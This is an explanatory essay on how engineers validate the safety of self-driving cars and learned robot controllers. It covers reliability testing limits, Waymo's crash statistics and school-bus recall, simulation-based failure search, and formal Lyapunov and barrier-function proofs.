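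### From aircraft software to test driving

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before robotaxis existed. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued that nobody could measure the reliability of life-critical software by testing it. The usual target for airliners is a catastrophic failure probability of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would cut that to about 340 years.

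Butler and Finelli also examined ways to avoid such long tests. One was to extrapolate from how quickly failures became rarer during debugging, but reaching such low rates that way would also take too long. Another was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail with probability 10⁻⁴ and their failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 10⁻¹². But experiments had shown that programmers working separately tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Showing that failures are independent enough to reach the target would take as much testing as measuring the combined system directly.

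Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in 2016. To show a death rate no higher than the 1.09 per 100 million miles of the time, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred test cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone and needed other methods, such as simulation.

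The required mileage now looks more attainable. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and Quartz (2026) put the total through March at over 220 million. At that pace of about four million miles a week, the fleet covers 272 million miles in 16 months. But its cars drive most of these miles while carrying the public, so the evidence comes after the decision to deploy them. The pace is also too slow to test each software release separately, and 8.8 billion miles would take about 42 years.

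### Guarantees that depend on predicting people

Instead of counting crashes, a developer might try to prove that the car will be safe. Many planning methods learn how other road users move, draw a region that should contain each one's future path with probability 1 − δ, and keep the car out of that region. If the prediction is right, the chance of a collision is at most δ. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (Cheng, Murray and Burdick, 2021) argued that these guarantees were far too weak for driving.

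The methods Cheng and colleagues reviewed allow a safety violation with a probability, δ, of 0.001 or more. If a guarantee with δ = 0.001 covers each ten-second stretch of driving, it allows a violation about every three hours. They estimate that human drivers achieve a δ below 10⁻⁷ and set the target for automated systems at 10⁻⁸. Over the same ten-second stretches, that target allows one violation in about 32 years of continuous driving, or about 8 million miles at 30 miles per hour. For comparison, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers on city streets is one crash with a serious injury or death per 4.8 million miles.

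They then tested whether learned models could support such a target, using drone recordings of cars on German motorways. For each car in the test data, they found training examples with similar surroundings and almost the same movement over the previous two seconds. They fitted a prediction to those examples and checked whether the car stayed within the predicted region for the next two seconds. The test favoured the models because their input included the lane each car was heading for and they were never tested on unfamiliar situations.

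Predictions based on a normal distribution were reasonable for δ of 0.01 or more but badly wrong below that, often by several orders of magnitude. Mixing up to four normal distributions didn't help. Enlarging the region to five standard deviations made it spread into the neighbouring lanes, so a cautious car could hardly drive alongside other vehicles.

Another approach makes no assumption about the distribution and draws the smallest region that contains a share 1 − δ of the training examples. The smallest δ at which this remained accurate fell in proportion to 1/N, where N is the amount of data, much as in the rule of three. If that trend continued, reaching 10⁻⁸ would require trillions of kilometres of driving data. All the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. Even with 40,000 examples of similar situations, a related method reached only about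 10⁻⁴, which is close to the 3/40,000, or 0.000075, given by the rule of three.

Cheng and colleagues cite a theorem from learning theory to argue that no other method can improve on this scaling. The theorem gives a worst case for learners that assume nothing about the distribution. A learner that correctly assumes its shape needs less data, but the assumption has to hold for events too rare to appear in the data. The power law that Chen, Huang and colleagues fitted to driving behaviour has the same problem if extended to 10⁻⁸.

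Combining sensors can help. If a laser scanner and a camera each miss an obstacle with probability 10⁻⁴ and their errors are independent, they both miss it with probability 10⁻⁸. Cheng and colleagues don't think independence is a fair assumption for predictions of human behaviour. They suggest adding rules that people are supposed to follow, such as a rule against slowing down to let someone merge and then speeding up to hit them. The guarantee would then depend on people following the rules.

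The argument is about how much safety a developer can guarantee, and a car may be much safer than that. A driver who leaves the predicted region doesn't necessarily cause a crash, since both cars can still brake or swerve. Measuring how often such recoveries succeed requires crash records.

### What the robotaxi record shows

Waymo's record is already strong evidence for outcomes more common than deaths. The table compares its crashes through June 2026 with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes, and include crashes that were someone else's fault.

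| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |

Even with only three crashes to go on, the 95% upper limit is 0.03 serious crashes per million miles, about a seventh of the human benchmark, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference. The count could rise, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report.

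The improvement varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the benchmark, while rear-end injury crashes were 48% below. There were 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment against an expected 13, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

Waymo does this analysis itself, but it uses crash reports that NHTSA requires, and others can download the data. It adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the result shows an improvement over current traffic, which is a lower standard than an attentive driver. The comparison covers only surface streets in cities without much snow.

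A peer-reviewed 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* by Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo researchers, supports the general result at a lower mileage, 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% below the human benchmark, and those that injured cyclists or motorcyclists were 82% below it. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims instead of crash reports, covering 25 million miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% below those for all human drivers and 90% below those for people driving recent car models, so newer vehicles can't explain much of the gap.

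At the national average, about three people would die in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo says that this mileage is too low for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. It doesn't report fatal crashes separately, but includes them in a category with three crashes, so at most three of the crashes it has counted were fatal. The 95% upper limit on the rate of fatal crashes is 1.1 per 100 million miles if none of the three were fatal, and 2.9 if all of them were.

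Comparing this with the national death rate is only a rough check. The national figure includes motorways and country roads. It also counts deaths per mile driven by all vehicles, while a company's record includes every crash that involves one of its cars. These methods give different rates because an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. In 2022 there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles nationally but 3.3 crashed vehicles, and a fleet should be compared with the second figure. The same correction for fatal crashes would raise the human benchmark and reduce the mileage needed to match it.

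The large reduction in serious injuries makes it likely that deaths are also less common, unless Waymo's rare serious crashes are unusually deadly. Waymo's figures pool all software releases, because splitting the miles by release would leave too few for each. The figures can therefore show that the service has been safer than human driving overall even if a particular release has a dangerous fault.

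### The school-bus fault

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing red lights or has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on. According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had long included a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release deployed in September changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so it could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and make the car drive on.

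NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a news report about a car in Atlanta that drove around a bus while children were getting off. Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. As Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation.

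The school district in Austin, Texas, objected that five more incidents had occurred in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. Those incidents may not show that the update failed, because some cars didn't have it until 17 November. But incidents continued after that date. Blad reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) that Austin had recorded 23 incidents and Atlanta nine by late January 2026.

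In one of the later incidents, on 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The board, which investigates accidents, has not yet determined the probable cause, but correcting the car's predictions would not necessarily prevent a mistake by a remote assistant.

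On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The query does not establish that the fix failed, and the cause of the later incidents is not public.

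The fix could have lowered the rate of violations even if most incidents came after it, since the later period was longer. Suppose there were 12 violations in 24,000 encounters with stopped buses before the fix and 15 in 90,000 afterwards. Most violations would have come after the fix, although the rate had fallen by two thirds. Calculating the real rates requires the number of encounters. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for this number for every car. Publicly, Waymo has said only that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly".

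With some assumptions, the rule of three can estimate how many clean encounters would be convincing. Suppose the fleet meets 3,000 stopped buses in a school week. Over the roughly eight weeks when the faulty release was in use, it would have met 24,000, so the 12 citations would correspond to one per 2,000 encounters.

| Conclusion at 95% confidence | Encounters without a citation | School weeks |
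|---|---|---|
| The rate is below the earlier 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | 2 |
| It is below a tenth of the earlier rate | 60,000 | 20 |
| It is below a hundredth of the earlier rate | 600,000 | 200 |

Waymo's statement covers about 20 school weeks, excluding the summer holidays. If the assumptions are roughly right, the citation rate has fallen to less than a tenth of its autumn 2025 level. That would be good evidence of an improvement, but not that the November fix caused it, because incidents continued after the fix and Waymo may have changed other things by March. Citations also depend on a bus camera recording the violation and the police acting on it. A count of violations from the cars' own logs, together with the number of encounters under each software version, would be much better evidence.

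## Searching for the conditions in which a controller fails

Failures turn up slowly on the road because nobody chooses which situations a car meets. In a simulator, a program can set the conditions, such as when a pedestrian steps off the kerb, and concentrate on those that make the controller fail. Engineers use different methods depending on whether they want to find a failure they can study and fix, estimate how probable failure is, or map the boundary between the conditions the controller can handle and those in which it fails.

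*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods that run simulations and record what happens, without analysing how the controller works inside. These methods can handle neural networks that are too large for formal proof, but a search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists.

### Finding one failure

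*Falsification* is the search for any conditions in which a controller violates a stated requirement. Corso and colleagues give the example of a requirement that two aircraft never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Random trials may take a very long time to produce a violation, so the search needs a measure of how close each run came to failure. For two cars, this *safety margin* could be the smallest distance between them during the run, minus the required distance.

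The search program simulates a run with disturbances, such as gusts, sensor errors or other people's movements, and calculates the margin. It then changes the disturbances in a way that should reduce the margin and runs the simulation again. Once the margin falls below zero, it has found a failure.

A run can have a large margin even when a slightly different start would lead to failure. In the opening example of a plant with limited commands, the learned controller recovers from any start within 0.6 of zero. Suppose the requirement is that the state stays below 1, and the margin is 1 minus the largest state in the run. A start at 0.5 has a margin of 0.5, and a start at 0.599 still has a margin of about 0.4. From 0.601, the state grows at every step and passes 1 at the ninth. The margin guides the search in the right direction here, but it does not show how close a start is to one that fails.

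A search based only on the margin may also return failures that hardly ever happen, such as a pedestrian sprinting into the side of a car. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely failure instead. It uses reinforcement learning, as *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) explains. The learning program controls the surroundings and receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for improbable disturbances. If a sprint has a probability of one in ten million and two hesitations have a probability of one in a thousand each, the hesitations together are ten times as likely as the sprint. When both lead to a crash, the program should settle on the hesitations, and developers have more reason to fix that failure.

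Falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). Developers can fix that failure and search again, but they still won't know how often the controller would fail in use.

### Estimating the probability of failure

Engineers can't simply count the failures in such a search, because the program chose unusual conditions on purpose. *Importance sampling* corrects for that choice. Let p(x) be the probability of conditions x in operation and q(x) the probability with which the test program picks them. The estimate from N runs is

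P(failure) ≈ (1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that failed

Suppose strong gusts occur in 0.1% of a drone's flights, and the controller fails in 20% of those flights and in no others. The failure probability is then 0.02%, and a thousand ordinary simulations have an 82% chance of producing no failures. If half of the simulations instead include strong gusts, about 100 of a thousand runs fail. Each failure is weighted by the gusts' real frequency divided by their frequency in the simulations, 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.02%. Its typical error is about a tenth of that value. Ordinary simulation would need about 555,000 runs to be as accurate.

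The estimate can be very inaccurate if q gives too little probability to some of the failures. Suppose the controller also fails in one calm flight in 10,000 because of an unsuspected fault, which raises the true probability of failure to 0.03%. The test includes only about 500 calm flights, so there is a 95% chance that it contains no such failure. The estimate then stays near 0.02%, and the error can't be detected from the data. If one of these failures does occur, its weight is about 2, and the estimate jumps to 0.22%.

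The estimate also depends on p, the assumed frequency of each disturbance. In the simulations by Chen, Huang and colleagues, human drivers crashed at a roughly realistic rate or not at all, depending on the distribution assumed for their deviations. Importance sampling would produce either result faster, but it wouldn't show which is right.

If q covers the failures well, the same runs can serve other purposes. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that a program that estimates the failure probability also finds failures and can identify the most likely one.

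The best-known use in driving dates from 2023, when Shuo Feng and colleagues trained simulated traffic to confront a car with dangerous manoeuvres more often than real traffic does. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, they trained the networks that choose these manoeuvres on safety-critical data alone. This follows Liu and Feng's remedy for rarity, which is to discard the ordinary moments that add noise. The researchers then drove a real automated car on motorway and city test tracks, using augmented reality to add the simulated vehicles. They reported that the tests were 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving.

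At those rates, the 272 million failure-free miles needed to show that a vehicle matches the average US death rate would fall to between 2,720 and 272,000 miles. But the result would then depend on the assumption that the simulated traffic represents rare human behaviour well, which testing on public roads does not require.

### Sampling where outcomes are mixed

A map of the boundary between success and failure has to cover many combinations of conditions. Ten values for each of eight parameters would make 100 million combinations. Most trials would provide little information, because they would test conditions in which the controller almost always succeeds or almost always fails. Trials are most informative in conditions where both outcomes are common.

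*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) used this idea to test a simulated Franka robot arm that picks up and places objects. The first 10,000 trials were spread evenly over eight parameters, including friction, the object's mass and size, and the number of obstacles. Kim divided the range of each continuous parameter into ten parts and kept those where the arm succeeded in 30 to 70% of trials. Another 10,000 trials concentrated on these ranges. The success rate was 33.3% in the first stage and 63.9% in the second.

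The controller in these 20,000 trials followed a fixed script, so the resulting map says nothing directly about learned controllers. Kim fitted a smooth curve for the friction μ at which the arm succeeds half the time with an object of mass m in kilograms:

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m)/(3.691 − 1.400m)

A 0.1 kg object needs a friction of 0.43. For a 1 kg object, the formula gives 0.82, although Kim states 0.62 in the text. Above about 1.4 kg, the required friction exceeds the highest value tested. These figures are averages over the other six parameters as Kim sampled them.

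A 50% success rate is a low standard for a factory, and Kim's rule for deployment requires at least 92%. According to the fitted model, a 0.1 kg object needs a friction of 0.43 to reach 50% success and 1.11 to reach 92%. Kim also suggests two operating limits, a friction above 0.49 and a mass below 0.94 kg. An object with a friction of 0.5 and a mass of 0.9 kg satisfies both, but the model predicts success only about 35% of the time. Separate limits on friction and mass work poorly because the two parameters interact.

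### The boundary of a learned controller

Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026), in *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, measured how hard a push a simulated four-legged robot can withstand. They suddenly changed the robot's velocity in six directions and by ten amounts, from 0.5 to 5 metres per second, and tested each controller 100 times in each of the 60 conditions.

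Their own controller uses a learned network to adjust foot placement, forces and timing, and a conventional optimiser to turn these into joint commands. It survived 77% of the pushes on average, compared with 54% for a network that commanded the joints directly and 50% for a model-based controller without learning. For pushes to the left, half the runs failed at a push strength of 2.26 metres per second with the model-based controller and 4.19 with the new one.

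The comparison doesn't show that structured learning is better in general, because the new controller was trained on pushes of the same kind, up to 3 metres per second, while the joint-level network was trained with a standard recipe. Banuş and colleagues caution that a joint-level network could also be trained for this test.

The averages also depend on the choice of conditions, since a violent push counts as much as a mild one. The new controller survived every push of up to 2 metres per second, so it would have scored 100% in a test that stopped there. None of these percentages is an estimate of the probability of a fall in use, which also depends on how often each push occurs.

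Banuş and colleagues trained three copies of each learned controller from different random seeds. Copies of the new controller differed most near the boundary between survival and failure. For leftward pushes of 4 metres per second, their survival rates had a standard deviation of 14.7 percentage points, although the push speed they survived half the time ranged only from 3.95 to 4.26 metres per second. Survival falls so steeply there that a small shift in the boundary changes the survival rate a lot. A map made with one copy is therefore least reliable for another copy near the boundary.

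### Boundaries that are irregular or move

If a controller that survives a strong push always survives a weaker one in the same direction, engineers can easily find the boundary between the pushes it survives and those it doesn't. They test the middle of the range, keep the half that contains the change from success to failure, and repeat. Ten tests narrow the boundary to about a thousandth of the range. This method can miss failures that have successes on both sides. For example, a car may safely pass a pedestrian who crosses early or late but hit one who crosses in between. Tests of the earliest and latest crossings would find no failure.

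Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, found an irregular pattern of this kind. They simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian crossed the road and hesitated partway. They varied when the pedestrian started, how far the pedestrian walked before stopping, and how long the pause was. In 2% of the 1,294 runs, the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of the car's centre. Many of these unsafe runs formed one cluster, but others had much later starting times, and no simple rule separated safe runs from unsafe ones.

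Retraining can move the boundary outwards in one direction and inwards in another. When Banuş and colleagues trained their controller without the ability to adjust foot placement, the boundary for leftward pushes moved inwards by 1.19 metres per second, while the boundary for downward pushes moved outwards by 0.31.

In *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation*, Li, Liu and Zhao (2026) searched for pushes that made simulated humanoid robots fail, learned a correction for each, and added a rule for when to use it. To avoid turning successes into failures, the rule had to leave a set of recorded successful runs unchanged. Across four combinations of robot and movement, successes on 192 new pushes rose from 60 to 122, and none of the original controller's successes became failures.

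Without the protection, the total rose further, to 144. But the controller now failed eight of the 83 protected runs and 11 of the new pushes that the protected version had survived. Someone who looked only at the total would have preferred the unprotected version. A team that retrains a controller should rerun the old successes as well as the old failures.

A map also covers only the parameters the search varies. Fremont and colleagues kept the starting positions fixed, and Banuş and colleagues used flat ground and pushes that did not turn the robot. A search over the speeds and positions of school buses would not have revealed that a Waymo car could drive past one after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer.

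### Training on the failures

Failures found in simulation can become training data. Chen and colleagues, whose definition of recoverability appears in the opening section, call their version of this approach *failure-boundary learning*. They apply it to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands.

The controller first learns from 50 real demonstrations per task and a larger simulated set. It then practises in 128 parallel copies of a simulator that matches the real workspace. A program divides each task into stages, such as grasping and placing, and labels the stage in which a failed run broke down. Training gives credit for the stages completed and none for the stage that failed. To check the labels, Chen and colleagues reset the simulator to states along 192 failed runs and measured where recovery became unlikely. The labels were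 correct in 78% of runs, compared with 52% for always guessing the most common stage.

On a real arm in unfamiliar conditions, practice of this kind raised the number of successes from 37 to 65 out of 90. Doubling the real demonstrations without simulation hardly helped in these conditions. Most of the gain seems to come from practising in closed loop, because a standard reinforcement-learning method that used only the success or failure of each run reached 61. The four extra successes from locating the failures could easily be due to chance.

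### When the simulator is wrong

A search for failures tends to push a simulator into unusual conditions, such as slipping contacts and near-collisions, where its developers had little data to check it against. Some of the failures the search finds may therefore be simulator errors, and it may miss some real failures.

A controller that nearly always succeeds in one simulator can fail every test in another. Kim trained GR00T N1.6, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, on tasks in the LIBERO simulator, where it succeeded 97.65% of the time. In ROBOGATE's simulator, it and six other learned models failed in all 68 test scenes, while the scripted controller succeeded in all 68. Kim, who works for the company behind ROBOGATE, attributes the gap to differences in images, physics and objects, and argues that the script's success rules out a fault in the test set-up. But a script that calculates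 joint angles probably doesn't need the camera images or the step that converts a model's output into arm movements, so a fault in either could have gone unnoticed. Because the learned models failed in every scene, the results also don't show where the boundary lies between conditions in which they succeed and conditions in which they fail.

Some developers now replace the conventional simulator with a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what the robot's camera will show after each command. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models reproduce changes from success to failure. In each of two conventional simulators, they selected 60 pairs of similar scenes where a controller's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points between the two scenes. They then measured the success rates again with new runs, so that chance results in the selection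 would not distort the comparison.

In one pair of scenes from the RoboTwin simulator, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced the success rate from 100% to zero. Of seven world models, four predicted an improvement, one predicted no change and two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points. Across the RoboTwin pairs, the best model for each kind of change identified the less reliable scene in 69% of cases for position, 59% for rotation and 76% for size. Repeated runs of RoboTwin agreed in 95 to 100% of cases. On LIBERO, no model exceeded 18% for any kind of change, partly because a prediction of equal success in both scenes counted as wrong.

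The models also understated the size of the change in 95% of the RoboTwin comparisons. Part of this is unavoidable, since no prediction can overstate a drop from 100% to zero. Still, a team that relied on these models would expect performance to decline gradually where the controller fails abruptly. Zhang and colleagues tested the boundary only against other simulators, so their results don't show how well any simulator matches a real robot's boundary.

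Fremont and colleagues made that comparison with a real car. They repeated seven of their simulated pedestrian crossings on a test track, using a Lincoln sedan running Baidu's Apollo driving software and a dummy on a motorised platform. They counted a run as unsafe if the dummy came within 2.5 metres of the car's centre.

| Result in simulation | Crossings chosen | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
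|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with only safe cases nearby | 2 | 5 | 0 |

In one of the five unsafe runs in the first row, the car hit the dummy after the software had failed to detect it for at least a second. If simulated and real outcomes were unrelated, a difference this large between the first row and the other two would occur only about 1% of the time. The simulator was therefore useful for choosing track tests.

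It was much less accurate about individual runs. One crossing was safe in simulation but unsafe in one of its three track runs. The simulated car kept 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, the second-largest distance of the seven. The real car came within 1.94 metres on one run and stayed at least 5.7 metres away on the other two. The simulated distance did not indicate this risk, although the crossing was close to unsafe cases on the map, which did indicate it.

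This is direct evidence, but it covers one manoeuvre, one car and software from 2019. After five runs without a failure in the last row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. Fremont and colleagues also chose every crossing from the simulated results, so the experiment provides little evidence about failures that the simulator can't produce. Larger comparisons take a lot of labour, because eight people needed half a day to set up this one scenario and another half a day for about 25 runs.

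## Proving a safe region and staying inside it

A mathematical proof can cover every state in a region, including states that nobody has tested, while a search through simulated conditions can miss a failure that lies between two of its tests. The proof assumes a model of the plant and a limit on how wrong that model can be, so it applies to the real machine only if the limit is correct.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

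A marble in a bowl loses energy to friction until it comes to rest at the bottom, whatever path it takes. A *Lyapunov function* V extends this argument to other systems. It gives every state a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and that must fall at every step of the closed loop. If V falls throughout the set of states where it is below some level c, a plant that starts in this set can't leave it, because V would have to rise. The plant ends up at the target, so the whole set lies inside the controller's region of attraction.

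The condition involves only one step from each state, so checking it doesn't require calculating a complete run. In the opening section's example, x(next) = 2x + u, the learned controller never sent a command larger than 0.6. With V = |x|, a state between 0.3 and 0.6 moves to 2x − 0.6, which is smaller than x whenever x is below 0.6. States closer to zero reach zero in one step. This proves that the controller succeeds from every state less than 0.6 from zero.

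A *barrier function* b is used to prove that the plant stays within limits. It is zero or positive at safe states and negative elsewhere, and at each step it may lose at most a fixed share of its value, such as half. A plant that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, because b never drops below zero. The plant doesn't have to settle anywhere. For example, a drone with a barrier function for the walls of a room can fly freely inside the room.

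### A region that rests on one assumed number

Suppose an engineer has fitted a model and designed a controller, and the model predicts a closed loop of x(next) = 0.5x. The data cover states up to a distance r from zero, and the model is exact there. Farther out, the engineer assumes that its error grows by at most 0.8 per unit of distance. For |x| above r, the next state then satisfies

|x(next)| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.8(|x| − r)

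With V = |x|, the state is certain to shrink if the right side is smaller than |x|, which is true whenever |x| is below 2.67r. For r = 1, a state of 2.5 moves to at most 2.45 and keeps shrinking, but a state of 3 could move to 3.1.

More measurements between −r and r would not change this region, because the model is already exact there. Data out to 2r would double the region to 5.33r, provided the controller could still achieve x(next) = 0.5x that far out. The engineer could collect these data safely, since the plant returns from anywhere within 2.67r. In this ideal case, each round of experiments multiplies the region by 2.67 until the command limits stop the expansion.

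All of this depends on the assumed 0.8. The table shows the guaranteed region for other values.

| Assumed error growth per unit of distance | State guaranteed to shrink |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | everywhere |
| 0.6 | within 6r |
| 0.8 | within 2.67r |
| 1.0 | within 2r |
| 2.0 | within 1.33r |

The data contain no information about this number. Every error measured inside r is zero, so an engineer who estimated the growth from those errors would get zero and conclude that the controller works everywhere. If the true value is 1.0, the plant can diverge when started at 2.5r, even though the proof based on 0.8 covers that starting point.

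Random disturbances narrow the region from both sides. With r = 1 and disturbances of up to 0.1, the state is certain to shrink only when it is between 0.2 and 2.33. The plant then settles near the target instead of at it. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) treats the same kind of problem, with a disturbance limit that varies with the state, and tests its method on six simulated systems.

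### Error bounds and reachability

A *Gaussian process* can replace the single growth number with a bound that varies from state to state. It treats the unknown part of the plant's behaviour as a random function. The engineer chooses a *kernel*, a formula for how closely the function's values at two states are related. The method uses the measurements to calculate an estimate and a standard deviation for every state. The standard deviation is small near the data and larger farther away. A robust design method looks for a controller that works for every error within, say, three standard deviations. The result holds with high probability if the kernel and the assumed noise suit the plant.

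Other ways of bounding the error need other assumptions. According to Schoellig and colleagues, bounds for regression require a linear structure or a chosen set of formulas, and bounds for neural networks require a limit on how steeply the function can change. They warn that Bayesian regression, which also produces error bars, is overconfident when the chosen formulas don't fit the plant. This is another case of misspecification, and it makes both the model and the guarantee wrong.

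*Reachability analysis* treats control as a game between a controller that tries to keep the plant within its limits and an opponent that chooses the worst disturbance the error bound allows. For each starting state, a program calculates how close the plant comes to breaking a limit when both sides play perfectly. The states from which the plant never breaks a limit form the largest safe set for the assumed dynamics. This is the recoverable set under worst-case disturbances.

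The calculation usually runs on a grid of states, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 values per variable has a million points for three variables and a trillion for six. Methods that split a plant into loosely connected parts can handle more variables, but not every plant can be split this way.

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, combined reachability with a Gaussian process. Their learned controller may send any command while the drone's state is inside the safe set, and a precomputed safe controller takes over at the border. They also proved that if the error bound holds all along one contour of the computed safety margin, the safe controller can keep the drone inside that contour even if the bound is wrong elsewhere. This works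 because the drone's state changes continuously, so it can leave a set only by crossing the set's border.

Nobody knows in advance which contour will keep the drone safe, so the system compares the drone's measured motion with the bound during flight and intervenes earlier when the motion falls outside it. In the experiment, a small quadrotor learned by reinforcement learning to follow a vertical path near the ground and never crashed, although the safety analysis treated it as a simple point mass. The researchers then switched on a fan that the drone had never encountered. The drone backed away from the disturbed air when the check was running, but without the check it could hit the ground even under the safe controller.

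### Machine-checked proofs for neural networks

One neural network can serve as the controller and another as the Lyapunov function. Training reduces violations of the Lyapunov condition at sampled states, and a program called a verifier must then prove there are none between the samples.

Many verifiers calculate bounds over a whole box of states. Suppose the task is to prove that x(1 − x) stays below 0.4 for all x between 0 and 1. The true maximum is 0.25, but if the verifier bounds each factor separately, both can be as large as 1, so the bound on the product is 1, which is too high. Splitting the range in half and bounding the product on each half lowers the bound to 0.5, and splitting the range into quarters lowers the bound to 0.375, which completes the proof.

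This method is called *branch and bound*. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains, a verifier can split the problem by input range or by whether a particular neuron is on or off. It stops when it has proved the property for every piece or found a counterexample in one. Cutting each variable's range into quarters produces 4,096 boxes for six variables and about 17 million for twelve, so good bounds matter a great deal.

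Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, verified controllers for plants with two state variables in about four seconds each. An older solver, dReal, took between two minutes and eleven hours. The new verifier needed 21 hours for a pole on a cart, which has four state variables. For a drone with six state variables, they could prove only that it never leaves one particular set, and this took 58 hours.

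They also trained a controller for a drone with twelve state variables. More than a million simulated runs from the claimed region all reached the target, so by the rule of three, fewer than about three in a million random starts there should fail. But a longer search often found states that violated the Lyapunov condition. Such a violation means that the proposed function does not prove the controller's success, though the controller may still reach the target from that state.

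Verification time depends on more than the size of the network. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) verified a neural barrier function with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in 145 seconds, after dividing the states into about 9,000 regions. A smaller network, with two layers of 64 neurons, took 36 minutes and required three million regions on a different problem.

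*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) handles a system with ten state variables by proving a different property. It shows that two flights of a simulated drone that start differently move closer together at a guaranteed rate, as long as they stay well inside a stated region, which includes tilts of up to 22.5 degrees. Checking the condition for this directly would have meant checking more than 10³⁰ cases, but an existing theorem reduced these to 1,024. The number still doubles with each extra state variable.

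Their proof does not guarantee that the drone stays in the region or that its motors can deliver the commands. Some simulated flights left the region, though the controller brought them back. The table compares the largest cases in the three works. The times come from different computers and different kinds of proof.

| System | What the proof covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, 4 state variables (Li and colleagues) | Every run from a large region ends near the target | 21 hours |
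| Drone, 6 state variables (Li and colleagues) | The drone never leaves one set | 58 hours |
| Barrier network with 512 hidden neurons (Vertovec and colleagues) | Some permitted command always keeps the plant safe | 2.4 minutes |
| Drone, 10 state variables, two networks with 64 hidden neurons each (Harapanahalli and colleagues) | Flights converge while they stay in the region | 11 minutes, including training |

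Safety is harder to prove when a plant is subject to random disturbances. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) gives guarantees for such plants, but its method handles only up to five state variables. The paper reports that this is more than earlier methods could handle.

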